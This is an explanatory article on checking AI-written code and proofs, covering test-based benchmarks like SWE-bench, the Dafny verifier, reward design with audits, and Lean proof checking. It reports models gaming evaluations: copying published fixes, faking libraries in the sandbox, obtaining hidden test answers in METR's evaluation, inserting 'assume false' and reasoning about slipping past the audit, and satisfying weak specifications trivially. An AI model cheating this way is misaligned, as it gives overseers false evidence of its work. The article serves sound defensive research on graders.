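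Over-strict tests also favour models that have memorised the answer. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the reference patch or details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it had memorised the parameter from the software's release notes.

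OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but retracted the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and confirmed 200 as broken (27.4% of the 731). Engineers, five per task, identified 249 (34.1%). Some tasks were broken because their tests covered too little, so incomplete patches could pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the 731 tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken may be somewhat low, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

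*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89, a total of 66%. This is far above OpenAI's estimate, partly because it includes 223 tasks in which only grading files changed and 15 in which the new wording fixed no defect. Many of the problems were unrelated to the model's code. The grader for Go projects ran the whole project's tests, which sometimes ran out of memory or time. Another grader started up to 128 processes for a small test file, crashed and reported that no tests had run.

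Dan and colleagues tested each rewritten description by having an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch solve the task from the new text alone, with a solution that passed the hidden tests. Other benchmarks could copy this method. They also confirmed that every reference patch passes and that an empty patch always fails. On the 642 remaining tasks, the best system they tested solved 99.4%.

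### Tests that accept wrong patches

Dan and colleagues removed 33 tasks because their tests were insufficient, but they wrote almost no new tests. For 100 of the 642 tasks, Rajan then asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 for patches that would pass the tests without solving the task. At least one such patch passed in 23 tasks, and Rajan confirmed each gap with an extra test that the reference solution passed and the wrong patch failed. The repair had therefore done much more to stop tests from rejecting correct patches than to stop them from accepting wrong ones.

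Rajan's main experiment used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The attacking model saw the issue, the tests that the patch had to pass and the first 30 lines of the reference patch. Whenever one of its patches passed, Rajan ran it and the reference on 6 to 12 further inputs. With the older Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 tasks (22.4%) accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference. With Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%, and without the excerpt from the reference patch it was 32.0%. The rate thus depends on the attacker as well as the tests. (The paper's first version gave 28.6%, and other papers still quote a figure of 28.5%. In three of the tasks it counted, only the correct fix had passed.)

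Code that behaves differently from the reference isn't always wrong. Counting only differences on inputs that the issue mentions lowers the rates to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. The 49 tasks also come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

These figures show how many tasks have tests that can accept a wrong patch when a model looks for one. Rajan instead estimated how many accepted patches are wrong, by examining 873 that other developers had used to train a coding model because the patches had passed their tests. On inputs that the issue described, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference. A language model reviewed these differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. The sample excluded patches identical to the reference, so the rate among all accepted patches is probably slightly lower. In a sample of 384 patches from another training set, the rate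 was 2.3%.

| Audit | Cases examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | 138 tasks that o3 often failed, out of 500 | 59.4% had seriously flawed tests or descriptions |
| OpenAI, SWE-Bench Pro | 731 tasks, 286 of them reviewed in depth | 27.4% (agents) or 34.1% (engineers) were broken |
| Rajan, SWE-bench Verified | 49 tasks under attack | 22.4% or 57.8% accepted a patch that differed from the reference |
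| Rajan, SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 100 tasks under attack, out of 642 | 23% accepted a wrong patch |
| Rajan, training data | 873 patches that had passed | 6.9% were wrong, according to a model's review |

It is hard to judge whether a passing patch is wrong. On DeepSWE, another benchmark for coding agents, *TestJack*'s method refuted 43.5% of passing attempts, while Rajan confirmed errors in only 12 of 1,344 passing patches, or 0.9%. The two audits used different models and attempts, but much of the disagreement may come from the rule used to count a difference as an error. In Rajan's audit, 40% of the patches, a share close to *TestJack*'s, behaved differently from the reference on a stated requirement, and the figure fell to 0.9% only after several reviews by language models. Rajan's 0.9% is a lower bound, and no person checked the final verdicts.

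### Keeping the tests and the verdict out of reach

These rates all assume that the grader ran the intended tests on the submitted code. A program that can read the expected outputs can simply return them, and one that can alter the tests, the grading software or the recorded result can pass whatever it computes. For the sum of squares, the program should receive only the input 4. A separate process that the program can't read or change should hold the expected output, 30, compare the program's answer with it and record the result. Ma and colleagues state the general rule that the reward must come from information the model cannot fabricate.

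Coding agents make this harder because they work for a long time in the project's environment. The original SWE-Bench Pro graded each patch in the same sandbox the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues report that some agents, unable to download a software library, made an imitation of it outside their patch, and their code then passed the tests. The revised benchmark saves only the patch, applies it to a fresh copy of the project and runs the tests there, where these attempts failed. An imitation inside the patch would be carried into the fresh copy, so Dan and colleagues also inspect the patches.

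A model may also pass the tests by copying a published answer. SWE-Bench Pro's tasks come from public projects, and one frontier model copied the published fix on 351 of the tasks it solved. When Dan and colleagues blocked access to the site with the fixes, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks. Their revised benchmark lets the agent contact only the server that runs the model, and it removes the project's later history from the sandbox.

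Inspection before training doesn't find every gap. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training groups of agents by reinforcement learning, describes 305 repairs to 114 collections of tasks during one training run, although its developers had audited the tasks beforehand. Some public collections had exposed the correct fix or the names of hidden tests. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which stricter graders reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the rate of real successes.

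A grader's own bugs can also produce wrong results. One of Rajan's scripts applied the parts of a patch that fit, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway. It should have stopped with an error and returned no verdict.

### Scoring runs that satisfied the tests by cheating

Some models pass tests by exploiting the evaluation, and the final score can depend mostly on how those runs are counted. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In some runs it obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer.

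METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

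The three estimates come from the same runs of the same model, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. METR considers none of them robust. Counting the cheating runs as failures may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no way to cheat. Discarding those runs leaves no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. A grader that recorded only whether the tests passed would have produced the estimate of more than 270 hours without revealing the cheating.

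## Proving generated code correct with a program verifier

A program verifier tries to prove that a program meets its formal specification for every permitted input, whereas tests can't rule out errors on inputs they don't include. Dafny is a programming language with its own verifier, Verus checks Rust programs, and Nagini checks Python programs. If Dafny accepts a program for the sum of squares, the proof covers n = 4 trillion as well as n = 4, even if nobody has ever run the program.

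### Specification, code and annotations

A program written for a verifier has three parts. The specification lists preconditions, which the inputs must satisfy, and postconditions, which the result must satisfy. The code computes the result. The annotations are hints for the proof and have no effect when the program runs. The most important annotations are loop invariants, conditions that must hold before a loop starts and after every pass through it. Another annotation, the termination measure, is a quantity that shrinks with each pass and can't shrink forever, so the loop must end.

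This Dafny program adds up the squares one by one:

```
method SumSquares(n: nat) returns (r: int)
  ensures 6*r == n*(n+1)*(2*n+1)
{
  r := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
    invariant 6*r == i*(i+1)*(2*i+1)
    decreases n - i
  {
    i := i + 1;
    r := r + i*i;
  }
}
```

The type nat limits n to natural numbers, so it acts as a precondition. The "ensures" line is the postcondition, which multiplies S(n) by 6 to avoid a division. The second invariant relates the running total r to i, the number of squares added so far.

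The verifier can't follow the loop pass by pass, because n can be any natural number. Instead it derives proof obligations, logical conditions that it must establish before it accepts the program. These are the main ones:

| Proof obligation | What the verifier must establish |
|---|---|
| The invariant holds at the start | With i = 0 and r = 0, 6·0 = 0·1·1 |
| Each pass preserves the invariant | If 6r = i(i+1)(2i+1), then 6(r + (i+1)²) = (i+1)(i+2)(2i+3) |
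| The postcondition holds at the end | If i ≤ n, i is not less than n, and 6r = i(i+1)(2i+1), then 6r = n(n+1)(2n+1) |
| The loop ends | n − i shrinks with each pass and never falls below 0 |

Preservation takes a little algebra:

i(i+1)(2i+1) + 6(i+1)² = (i+1)(2i² + 7i + 6) = (i+1)(i+2)(2i+3).

This is the original expression with i+1 in place of i, so the argument is an ordinary proof by induction.

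The verifier passes each obligation to an SMT solver such as Z3, which proves it by showing that no values violate it. The verifier accepts the program once the solver has proved every obligation.

Now suppose a model claims that the same loop computes T(n). It adds 6n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3) to the right-hand side of the postcondition and the matching term in i to the invariant. The new invariant holds at the start, since both sides are 0. In one pass, the left-hand side grows by 6(i+1)², but the right-hand side grows by

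6(i+1)² + 24i(i−1)(i−2).

The extra term is zero at i = 0, 1 and 2, so the invariant holds through the first three passes. The next pass, from i = 3 to i = 4, raises r from 14 to 30, but the invariant requires 54. The proof fails at this step, just beyond the last input of the four-point test.

A model could also keep the correct postcondition and submit a program that returns T(n) directly. The solver can then refute the obligation with n = 4, where 6·54 = 324 but 4·5·9 = 180.

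### The guarantee and its trusted base

If the verifier accepts a program, then for every input that meets the precondition, the program terminates, avoids errors such as reading past the end of an array, and returns a result that meets the postcondition. These guarantees apply to the verifier's model of the language. Dafny's integers, for example, have no upper limit. In a language with signed 64-bit integers, the sum of squares overflows once n is a little over three million, so a verifier for that language must also check for overflow. The model usually leaves out speed and memory too, so a loop that provably terminates can still exceed a grader's time limit.

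*Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, 2025) describes the software that Dafny relies on to verify and run a program. To verify the program, Dafny translates it into a simpler language called Boogie, which generates the proof obligations for the solver. To run it, Dafny's compiler translates it into a language such as C#, and that language's tools produce the executable. If the translation to Boogie loses an obligation, or the solver wrongly discharges one, the verifier can accept an incorrect program. If the compiler has a bug, the executable may give wrong answers even though the proof about the source code is correct. The trusted base therefore includes the translation to logic, the solver, the compilers and the runtime system.

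Nezamabadi and colleagues report that earlier researchers found soundness bugs in both Dafny's verifier and its compiler. *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (2018) ran tens of thousands of programs through six mature analysis tools and found soundness or precision problems in four of them. *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers* (2026) lists errors that random testing found in VerCors, another verifier. A crash is much less serious than a soundness bug because it only reduces coverage.

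Nezamabadi and colleagues replaced part of the chain with software they had proved correct in the proof assistant HOL4. Their obligation generator and compiler handle a subset of Dafny with loops, arrays and recursive method calls. They compiled and ran 18 examples, and for two programs they also proved the generated obligations. This removes the SMT solver and the ordinary compiler from the trusted base, but users must still trust HOL4 and the formal description of what Dafny programs mean. For larger programs, an easier precaution is to run ordinary tests on the compiled code, which can expose a compiler bug that no source-level proof would.

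### Why a failed proof is not a refutation

A verifier can also reject correct programs. Without its second invariant, the sum-of-squares program still computes the right sum, but the verifier has no information about r when the loop ends. The single line "r := n*(n+1)*(2*n+1)/6" is also correct, but to accept it the solver must prove that n(n+1)(2n+1) is divisible by 6 for every n, and it may well fail to do so without an annotation.

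Solvers are particularly unpredictable with statements that contain "for all". They choose which cases to try using heuristics that depend on the exact form of the query, as Donaldson (2026) explains in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*. Renaming a variable or reordering two assertions can make a proof that previously succeeded fail or run out of time. Donaldson cites reports from Amazon Web Services, a heavy user of Dafny, that verified code stopped verifying after small, apparently unrelated edits. On one project this delayed deployments.

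A timeout means only that the solver found no proof within the limit. It doesn't identify an input on which the program fails, and the solver might find a proof on a faster computer or with a slightly different annotation. Ma and colleagues, who trained models against Dafny and Nagini, allow 30 seconds for a Dafny check and 90 for a Nagini check, and treat a timeout as a failure. This is safe, as it is for formulas that a computer algebra system can't decide, but some of the programs they count as failures may be correct and have valid proofs.

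In two of their published runs, verifying the same correct program depended on a single assertion. The program decides whether a key occurs exactly once in an array. Its loop counts occurrences among the first i elements, and at the end i equals the length of the array. Dafny did not infer that the first i elements were then the whole array. In one run, the model added an assertion that the two sequences were equal, and the program verified on the fourth submission. In the other, it never added that assertion and ran out of turns after 18 submissions.

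### A reward for partial proofs

Ma and colleagues used two collections of tasks. DafnyBench consists of human-written Dafny programs, mostly algorithms and operations on data structures. *SWE-Proof* pairs each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with a Nagini model, a small Python program that captures the behaviour the bug fix requires. In annotation repair, the model receives a correct program without its annotations and must supply them. In code generation, it receives only the specification and must write both the code and the annotations. The model has up to 20 turns to run the verifier, read the error messages and submit new versions.

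With a binary reward, GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, even if one attempt was a single line short of a proof. Ma and colleagues therefore give credit for each obligation that a program meets. They sort the obligations into five categories, namely postconditions, preconditions of called functions, safety conditions such as array bounds, loop invariants, and termination. For category c, let N_c be the number of obligations in the task and e_c the number of failures that the verifier reports. The score for the category is

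r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c,

and the obligation ratio is the weighted average over the categories that the task contains:

Ω = Σ w_c r_c / Σ w_c.

| Category | Weight in code generation | Weight in annotation repair |
|---|---|---|
| Postconditions | 1 | 0.5 |
| Preconditions | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Safety | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Loop invariants | 0.25 | 1 |
| Termination | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Suppose a code generation task has two postconditions and two safety conditions, and a program fails one postcondition but meets every other condition. Then Ω = (1·½ + 0.5·1)/1.5, or about 0.67.

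The task sets the counts N_c, so they don't depend on what the model submits. If the model's own annotations counted, the model could earn credit by writing the invariant "true", which every loop preserves.

A fixed denominator doesn't prevent every inflated score, as another published run shows. The task was to find two numbers in an unsorted array that add up to a target. The model's first program used a method that works only on sorted arrays, but still got an Ω of 1. One of its invariants required i < j, and the loop could end only when i ≥ j. The verifier reported that the invariant failed but still assumed it when checking the postconditions after the loop. The invariant contradicted the exit condition there, which made anything provable. The failed invariants didn't lower Ω because they were the model's own. A later program used a correct method but had incomplete annotations, and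 its Ω was only 0.67, below that of the wrong program. Deducting credit for a program's own failed invariants would help.

Annotation repair has a second source of partial credit, which Ma and colleagues call hidden probes. The reward program inserts each annotation from a reference proof into the model's program as an assertion, then checks whether the verifier can prove it from the model's own annotations. A probe for the sum of squares might be 6r = i(i+1)(2i+1) at the top of the loop. If it were inserted as a loop invariant, the verifier could assume it when checking that the loop preserves it, so the probe would help to prove itself. When Ma and colleagues inserted probes as invariants with deliberately empty annotations, more than half passed. With assertions, the pass rate fell to about a third of that. They also discard probes that the verifier can prove without any annotations, which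 leaves most DafnyBench tasks with no probes.

### An audit that outranks the verifier

A model can make a verifier accept a worthless program by changing the specification. For the sum of squares, it could replace the postcondition with "true" or add a precondition that no input satisfies. It could also leave the specification unchanged and insert "assume false", which lets the solver prove any obligation that comes after it.

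Ma and colleagues audit every submission for both kinds of cheating, changing the specification and skipping the proof. The specification check compares the specification in the submitted program with the original. It allows changes in formatting or in the order of independent clauses, but it rejects the program if any clause has been removed, added, weakened or strengthened. The proof check searches for constructs that let a program skip a proof, such as unchecked assumptions, axioms and commands that switch off verification. It permits only those that the task's author had already used.

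The score of a submission is

s = Ω − 1·[audit failed] − 3·[proof check failed] + 2·[verified and audit passed],

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The constants produce this order:

| What the model does | Score |
|---|---|
| Submits a full proof with the specification intact | 2 to 3 |
| Submits an honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Alters the specification | −1 to 0 |
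| Submits nothing | −1.5 |
| Assumes what it had to prove | −2 or less |

Repeating an unchanged submission, or using a turn without a valid action, costs a further 0.25. An episode keeps its best submission.

In one run the model submitted an almost empty file, and Dafny reported success because the file contained nothing to prove. The specification check gave the file −0.6. In another run, the task required a whole number z with x < z² < y whenever y exceeds x by more than 2. No such number exists for x = 4 and y = 8, so no program can meet the specification. The model inserted "assume false", and Dafny reported success. The model had also dropped a method from the specification, so its score was 1 − 1 − 3 = −3. Its reasoning in the next turn discussed whether a differently worded assumption would get past the check, but it ran out of space before submitting one.

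Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the proof check can miss tricks that its list of forbidden constructs doesn't cover. A list of permitted constructs would be safer, because the check would then reject unforeseen tricks by default. At the start of training, between 10% and 45% of DafnyBench submissions failed the audit, depending on the size of the model. For the largest model, the failure rate fell to near zero. These rates count only the cheating that the audit can detect.

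The way the tasks were built may have left another gap. An appendix lists functions among the bodies the model must write in code generation, but the main text lists only methods, constructors and lemmas. If a postcondition required r = SumOfSquares(n) and the model had to define SumOfSquares, it could define the function as 0 and return 0. The program would then verify with the text of the postcondition unchanged. A specification check must therefore also freeze the definition of every function the specification uses.

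### Results on held-out tasks

The largest model Ma and colleagues trained was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters. On DafnyBench, they compared their reward with a binary reward and with training the model to imitate reference proofs. The percentages are the shares of held-out tasks where both the verifier and the audit accepted the final program.

| Training on DafnyBench | Code generation, 124 held-out tasks | Annotation repair, 129 held-out tasks |
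|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% | 67.4% |
| Imitation of reference proofs | 53.2% | 60.9% |
| Binary reward | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Partial credit and audit penalties | 93.5% | 76.7% |

In code generation, the two rewards differ by 28 tasks (116 against 88). In annotation repair they differ by two, which could easily be chance. Ma and colleagues tested each model on the held-out tasks every five training steps and reported the best result, so the figures for all the trained models are somewhat optimistic. They did this for both rewards, so it can hardly explain the 28-task gap.

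The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from partial credit alone, because the binary reward also lacked the penalties for cheating and for submitting nothing. In code generation, a second model that Ma and colleagues had trained to repair annotations rewrote those in every submission, and the better version counted. Each reward had its own repair model. Without one, the model trained with partial credit still reached 88.7%, so the repair models don't explain most of the gap.

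After training, the success rate on *SWE-Proof* rose from 56.3% to 100% for code generation and from 3.1% to 68.8% for annotation repair. Partial credit should matter most in annotation repair, where the untrained model almost never succeeded, but Ma and colleagues give no result for a binary reward on this benchmark. They state that the held-out sets contain 109 tasks for code generation and 58 for annotation repair, but no whole number of tasks out of 109 gives 56.3%, and none out of 58 gives 3.1% or 68.8%. All the percentages fit a sample of 32 tasks. A perfect score on only 32 tasks would be compatible with a true success rate of about 91%.

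A project can still be broken even when its Nagini model verifies. In a further experiment, Ma and colleagues asked the language model for both the Nagini program and a patch to the real code, and graded the patch with the project's withheld tests. The number of patches that passed rose from 65 to 79 of the 109 held-out tasks (59.6% to 72.5%). The reward also included results from the same kind of tests on the training tasks, so the increase can't be attributed to the verifier alone.

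In the final evaluation, 95 of the Nagini programs verified but only 79 patches passed, so for at least 16 tasks the model wrote a program that verified but failed to fix the project. This can happen because the method does not prove that the patch behaves like the Nagini program. To rule it out, a developer would have to verify the project's own code, which is much harder because real projects use many language features and libraries that the verifier may not support.

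### Rising reward on weak specifications

If the specification is too weak, a model can also earn full reward without altering it or assuming anything. In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 618 programming exercises translated into Dafny and kept 265 others for validation. A program earned a reward of 1 if it verified and passed the anti-cheating checks, 0.1 if it passed those checks and compiled but did not verify, and 0 otherwise.

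| Training step | Training reward | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not given | 0.022 |
| 430 | 0.595 | 0.581 |
| 500 | 0.752 | 0.539 |

In the last 70 steps, training reward rose while validation reward fell. Some of the fall may be chance, because it is small for 265 exercises with one attempt each, and step 430 was the best of about a hundred evaluations. The widening gap between the two rewards is better evidence that the model was learning habits specific to the training exercises.

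Tan then inspected the model's outputs on five validation exercises that the training program had logged at every evaluation. In one, the postcondition required only that the result be at least 0, so the model returned 0 and Dafny correctly accepted it. In another, the specification contained a function that calculated the required area, and the model simply called it. That program returns the right answer, but writing it doesn't require the skill the exercise was meant to teach. The model had also moved towards short templates that compiled but failed verification, which earned the partial reward of 0.1. Five exercises are too few to establish how often the model earned reward in these ways.

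The anti-cheating checks compared the preconditions and postconditions with the originals, ignoring spaces, and searched for constructs such as "assume false". They would have detected a weakened postcondition, but there was no such change in the two exercises above, where the model satisfied the original specification exactly. A stricter comparison wouldn't help, because checking a specification for changes can't show whether the original expresses the intended task.

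Tan tried to fix this by filtering the data. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rated 2,334 Dafny tasks for how faithfully the specification matched the description, how much of the solution it gave away, and how difficult the task was. The filter kept 1,149 tasks. The same kind of training on these tasks raised the held-out reward from 0.003 to 0.247, but the reward then fell to 0.097. The filter had removed easy ways to earn reward, but it had also removed many of the tasks on which the model sometimes succeeded, so GRPO had much less to learn from.

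A later run used a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which received the verifier's error messages and had up to four attempts. The share of held-out tasks it solved rose from 5.4% before training to 31.1% after. The thesis's abstract compares the 31.1% with 9.7% from the previous run, but the 9.7% is a smaller model's average reward with a single attempt, and Tan warns against treating the comparison as a controlled test. The larger model also didn't learn much about repairing proofs. Of the 90 logged validation runs that succeeded, 87 succeeded on the first attempt. After a failed first attempt in training, the model often submitted an empty or nearly empty program.

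The models Ma and colleagues trained were better at recovering from failure. On DafnyBench code generation, the share of episodes that ended in a verified program after a failed first submission rose from 38.2% early in training to 53.7% late. The two projects differ in model, data, reward and number of turns, so their results cannot show which difference mattered most.

Tan's filter removed 149 of the 443 tasks from DafnyBench, about a third, because the specification was unfaithful or gave away the solution, or because the task was too easy. Ma and colleagues applied no comparable filter to the 750 code generation tasks behind the 93.5%, so some of the programs that their verifier and audit accepted may meet only a weak specification.

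## Checking a formal proof with a proof assistant

Dafny accepts a program when its solver reports that every obligation holds, so the user has to trust the solver. A proof assistant requires a complete proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Lean is the proof assistant AI developers use most.

### Statements, proof terms and the kernel

In Lean, a mathematical statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a term of that type. Programmers know simpler types, such as "whole number" or "list of words", which describe what kind of value an expression has. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, give the example "if P and Q, then Q and P". A proof of "P and Q" is a pair that contains a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof of the whole statement is therefore a function that takes such a pair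 and swaps its two parts:

fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩

The kernel works out the type of this function and compares it with the statement. If the function returned the pair unswapped, its type would be "if P and Q, then P and Q", and the kernel would reject it.

Writing such terms by hand is laborious, so people and models mostly use tactics, small programs that build the term. Here is a proof of the formula for the sum of squares. The file must first import Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library.

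```
def sumSq : ℕ → ℕ
  | 0 => 0
  | k + 1 => sumSq k + (k + 1)^2

theorem six_mul_sumSq (n : ℕ) :
    6 * sumSq n = n * (n + 1) * (2 * n + 1) := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih =>
    rw [sumSq, mul_add, ih]
    ring
```

| Part of the file | Plain reading |
|---|---|
| def sumSq, with its two cases | The sum of the first 0 squares is 0. The sum of the first k+1 squares is the sum of the first k, plus (k+1)². |
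| theorem six_mul_sumSq | For every natural number n, six times the sum equals n(n+1)(2n+1). |
| induction n with | Prove this for 0, then prove that if it holds for k, it holds for k+1. |
| zero => rfl | For 0, both sides come out as 0. |
| succ k ih => | Assume the formula for k, and call this assumption ih. |
| rw [sumSq, mul_add, ih] | Expand the sum up to k+1 by its definition, multiply out the 6, and use ih to replace six times the sum up to k by k(k+1)(2k+1). |
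| ring | By ordinary algebra, k(k+1)(2k+1) + 6(k+1)² = (k+1)(k+2)(2k+3). |

Lean builds one proof term from these lines. The main part of the term is the principle of induction, which in Lean is a function. It takes a proof for 0 and a method for turning any proof for k into a proof for k+1, and it returns a proof for every n. The kernel checks that both arguments have the required types.

Suppose that ring has a bug and sometimes reports that two different polynomials are equal. Someone uses it to "prove" the corresponding theorem for T(n), which would imply 6·30 = 324 at n = 4. The tactic can report success, but it must also supply a proof term, which the kernel checks without using that report. If Lean's logic is consistent, no term has the false theorem as its type, so the kernel will reject whatever ring supplies. A bug in a tactic can therefore waste time or lose a correct proof, but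 it ordinarily can't make a false theorem pass.

The word "ordinarily" allows for three exceptions, the most common of which is an axiom. The software around the kernel may also report success for a theorem the kernel never checked, as happened with some of DeepSeek's proofs in 2025. Finally, the kernel itself may have a bug, like the one Lean's developers fixed in late July 2026, according to the postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

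### Axioms and unfinished proofs

An axiom is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, propext, Classical.choice and Quot.sound, which ordinary mathematics in Lean uses freely. A file can declare others, and if it declares "0 = 1", the kernel will accept a proof of any statement from it.

Lean also uses an axiom for unfinished proofs. A user can write the placeholder `sorry` for a part to be proved later. Lean fills the gap with the axiom `sorryAx`, which provides a term of any type, and normally prints a warning. The kernel then accepts the theorem because the proof term is correct if one assumes the axiom.

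The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. If the list contains only the three standard axioms, the proof is complete by the rules of Lean's logic. According to the Lean Language Reference, `sorryAx` in the list means the theorem or something it depends on is unfinished.

### Comparison with computer algebra and SMT solving

| | Computer algebra system | SMT solver | Lean |
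|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces the evidence? | The system, which usually returns only a result | The solver, which returns values if it finds some and otherwise usually just "unsatisfiable" | The model or a tactic, in the form of a proof term |
| Can a second program recheck it? | Only by repeating the calculation | Values, yes. "Unsatisfiable", only if the solver also writes out a proof | Yes. One independent checker, nanoda, is written in Rust |
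| What must the user trust? | All the code that took part in the simplification | The solver and the program that translated the question for it | The kernel, the axioms, and the code that reads the statement |

Lean adds little for the sum of squares itself, because a short program that compares polynomial coefficients decides whether the formula holds for every n, and runs much faster. A proof assistant is worth using for claims that no such program can decide, or when the reasoning matters as well as the answer.

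### Using an outside solver, and trusting compiled code

A proof assistant can use an untrusted external solver if the solver supplies a certificate. For contradictory linear inequalities, the certificate is the list of multipliers described earlier. The solver finds the multipliers, and a tactic uses them to build a proof term. If the multipliers are wrong, the term doesn't prove a contradiction and the kernel rejects it. The trusted base is therefore the same as for a proof written by hand.

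When a calculation is too long for the kernel, Lean can run it as compiled code and accept the result through an axiom, as native_decide does. The tactic bv_decide, which handles questions about binary numbers of fixed length, sends the question to a SAT solver and then checks the solver's proof log with a program that has been proved correct in Lean. It also runs this program as compiled code and accepts the result through an axiom, so the user must trust the compiler as well as the kernel.

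The Lean Language Reference describes limited uses of compiled code in proofs as generally trustworthy, but advises more caution about letting any proof use it. Libraries can make the compiler replace a function with a faster version, and if the two versions ever disagree, someone can use the difference to construct an invalid proof. Independent checkers also can't recheck proofs that use compiled code, because they have no access to Lean's compiler.

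Up to version 4.28, all such proofs depended on one axiom, Lean.trustCompiler. Since version 4.29, bv_decide and the native option of the decide tactic add a separate axiom for each calculation. An audit that searches only for Lean.trustCompiler will miss these new axioms. Permitting only the three standard axioms catches them, and is the better rule for a checker that supplies reward, even though it rejects some correct proofs that need heavy computation.

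### The kernel's verdict as a reward

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is the best-known early system to learn from Lean's proof checks on a large scale. Its 3-billion-parameter neural network suggests tactics based on the current state of a proof, and a search program tries them in Lean. Each tactic carries a one-point penalty, which favours short proofs. If a tactic splits the goal into several parts, only the longest branch counts towards the penalty. The network learns from proofs and disproofs that Lean has verified, and the training program discards failed attempts.

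Hubert and colleagues needed far more formal problems than people had written, so they used a language model to translate about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements, with several versions of each problem. Many translations were wrong. On 50 representative Olympiad problems, the translation system succeeded 60% of the time. But a wrong translation was still a definite mathematical statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove, and this kind of training only required Lean to check proofs correctly for the statement it was given.

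At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, each after two to three days of further training on variants of the problem. A separate geometry system solved a fourth, bringing the total to 28 out of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. As a final check on every proof, Hubert and colleagues ran the complete file through the standard Lean program and confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

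*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler design, in which a language model writes the whole proof at once. It trains the model using GRPO, with a reward of 1 if Lean verifies the proof and 0 otherwise. The larger version (671 billion parameters) solved 88.9% of the test problems in miniF2F, a collection from school competitions, with up to 8,192 attempts per problem. It also solved 49 of 658 problems from the Putnam Competition, a much harder contest for undergraduates, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

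### Sparse rewards

When the verdict is all-or-nothing, many groups of attempts at hard theorems contain no successful proof, and those groups provide no training signal for GRPO. If a model proves a theorem once in a hundred attempts, a group of 32 attempts contains no success with probability 0.99³², or about 72%. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the probability is about 97%.

Ren and colleagues therefore trained only on problems that the model could already solve sometimes. Before this stage, they had also broken hard theorems into smaller ones. A general language model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote a proof sketch with `sorry` in place of each difficult step, and a smaller prover tried to fill the gaps. In the sum-of-squares proof, one such gap might be the algebra in the last step of the induction. Each step became a separate theorem for the model to practise on.

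This is a safer form of partial credit than the obligation ratio of Ma and colleagues, which gave full marks to a wrong program. The kernel checks each small theorem completely, so nobody has to decide how much credit an unfinished proof deserves. But proving the small theorems may not help if the sketch was a bad plan. For example, a sketch can include a false step that makes the main theorem easy to derive but is itself impossible to prove.

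AlphaProof dealt with sparse rewards partly by trying to disprove statements as well as prove them, so that it could also learn from false ones. Its training program prioritized new problems and those with mixed results, and allowed more search for problems that earlier attempts had failed to solve.

### The cost of compiling every proof

Lean must process every output before the training program can assign a reward. In each training iteration, Ren and colleagues generated 8,192 proofs, 32 for each of 256 theorems. Hubert and colleagues compiled some of the most-used tactics to C, which made them up to six times faster. They also limited the running time of each tactic and the size of numbers, because a single runaway calculation could hold up the search. Their main training run, counting both the neural network and Lean, took about 80,000 days of computing on one of Google's AI chips, or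 20 days on 4,000 of them.

Starting Lean afresh for each proof would be wasteful. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) used the Kimina Lean Server, which keeps many Lean processes running and sends proofs to them in parallel.

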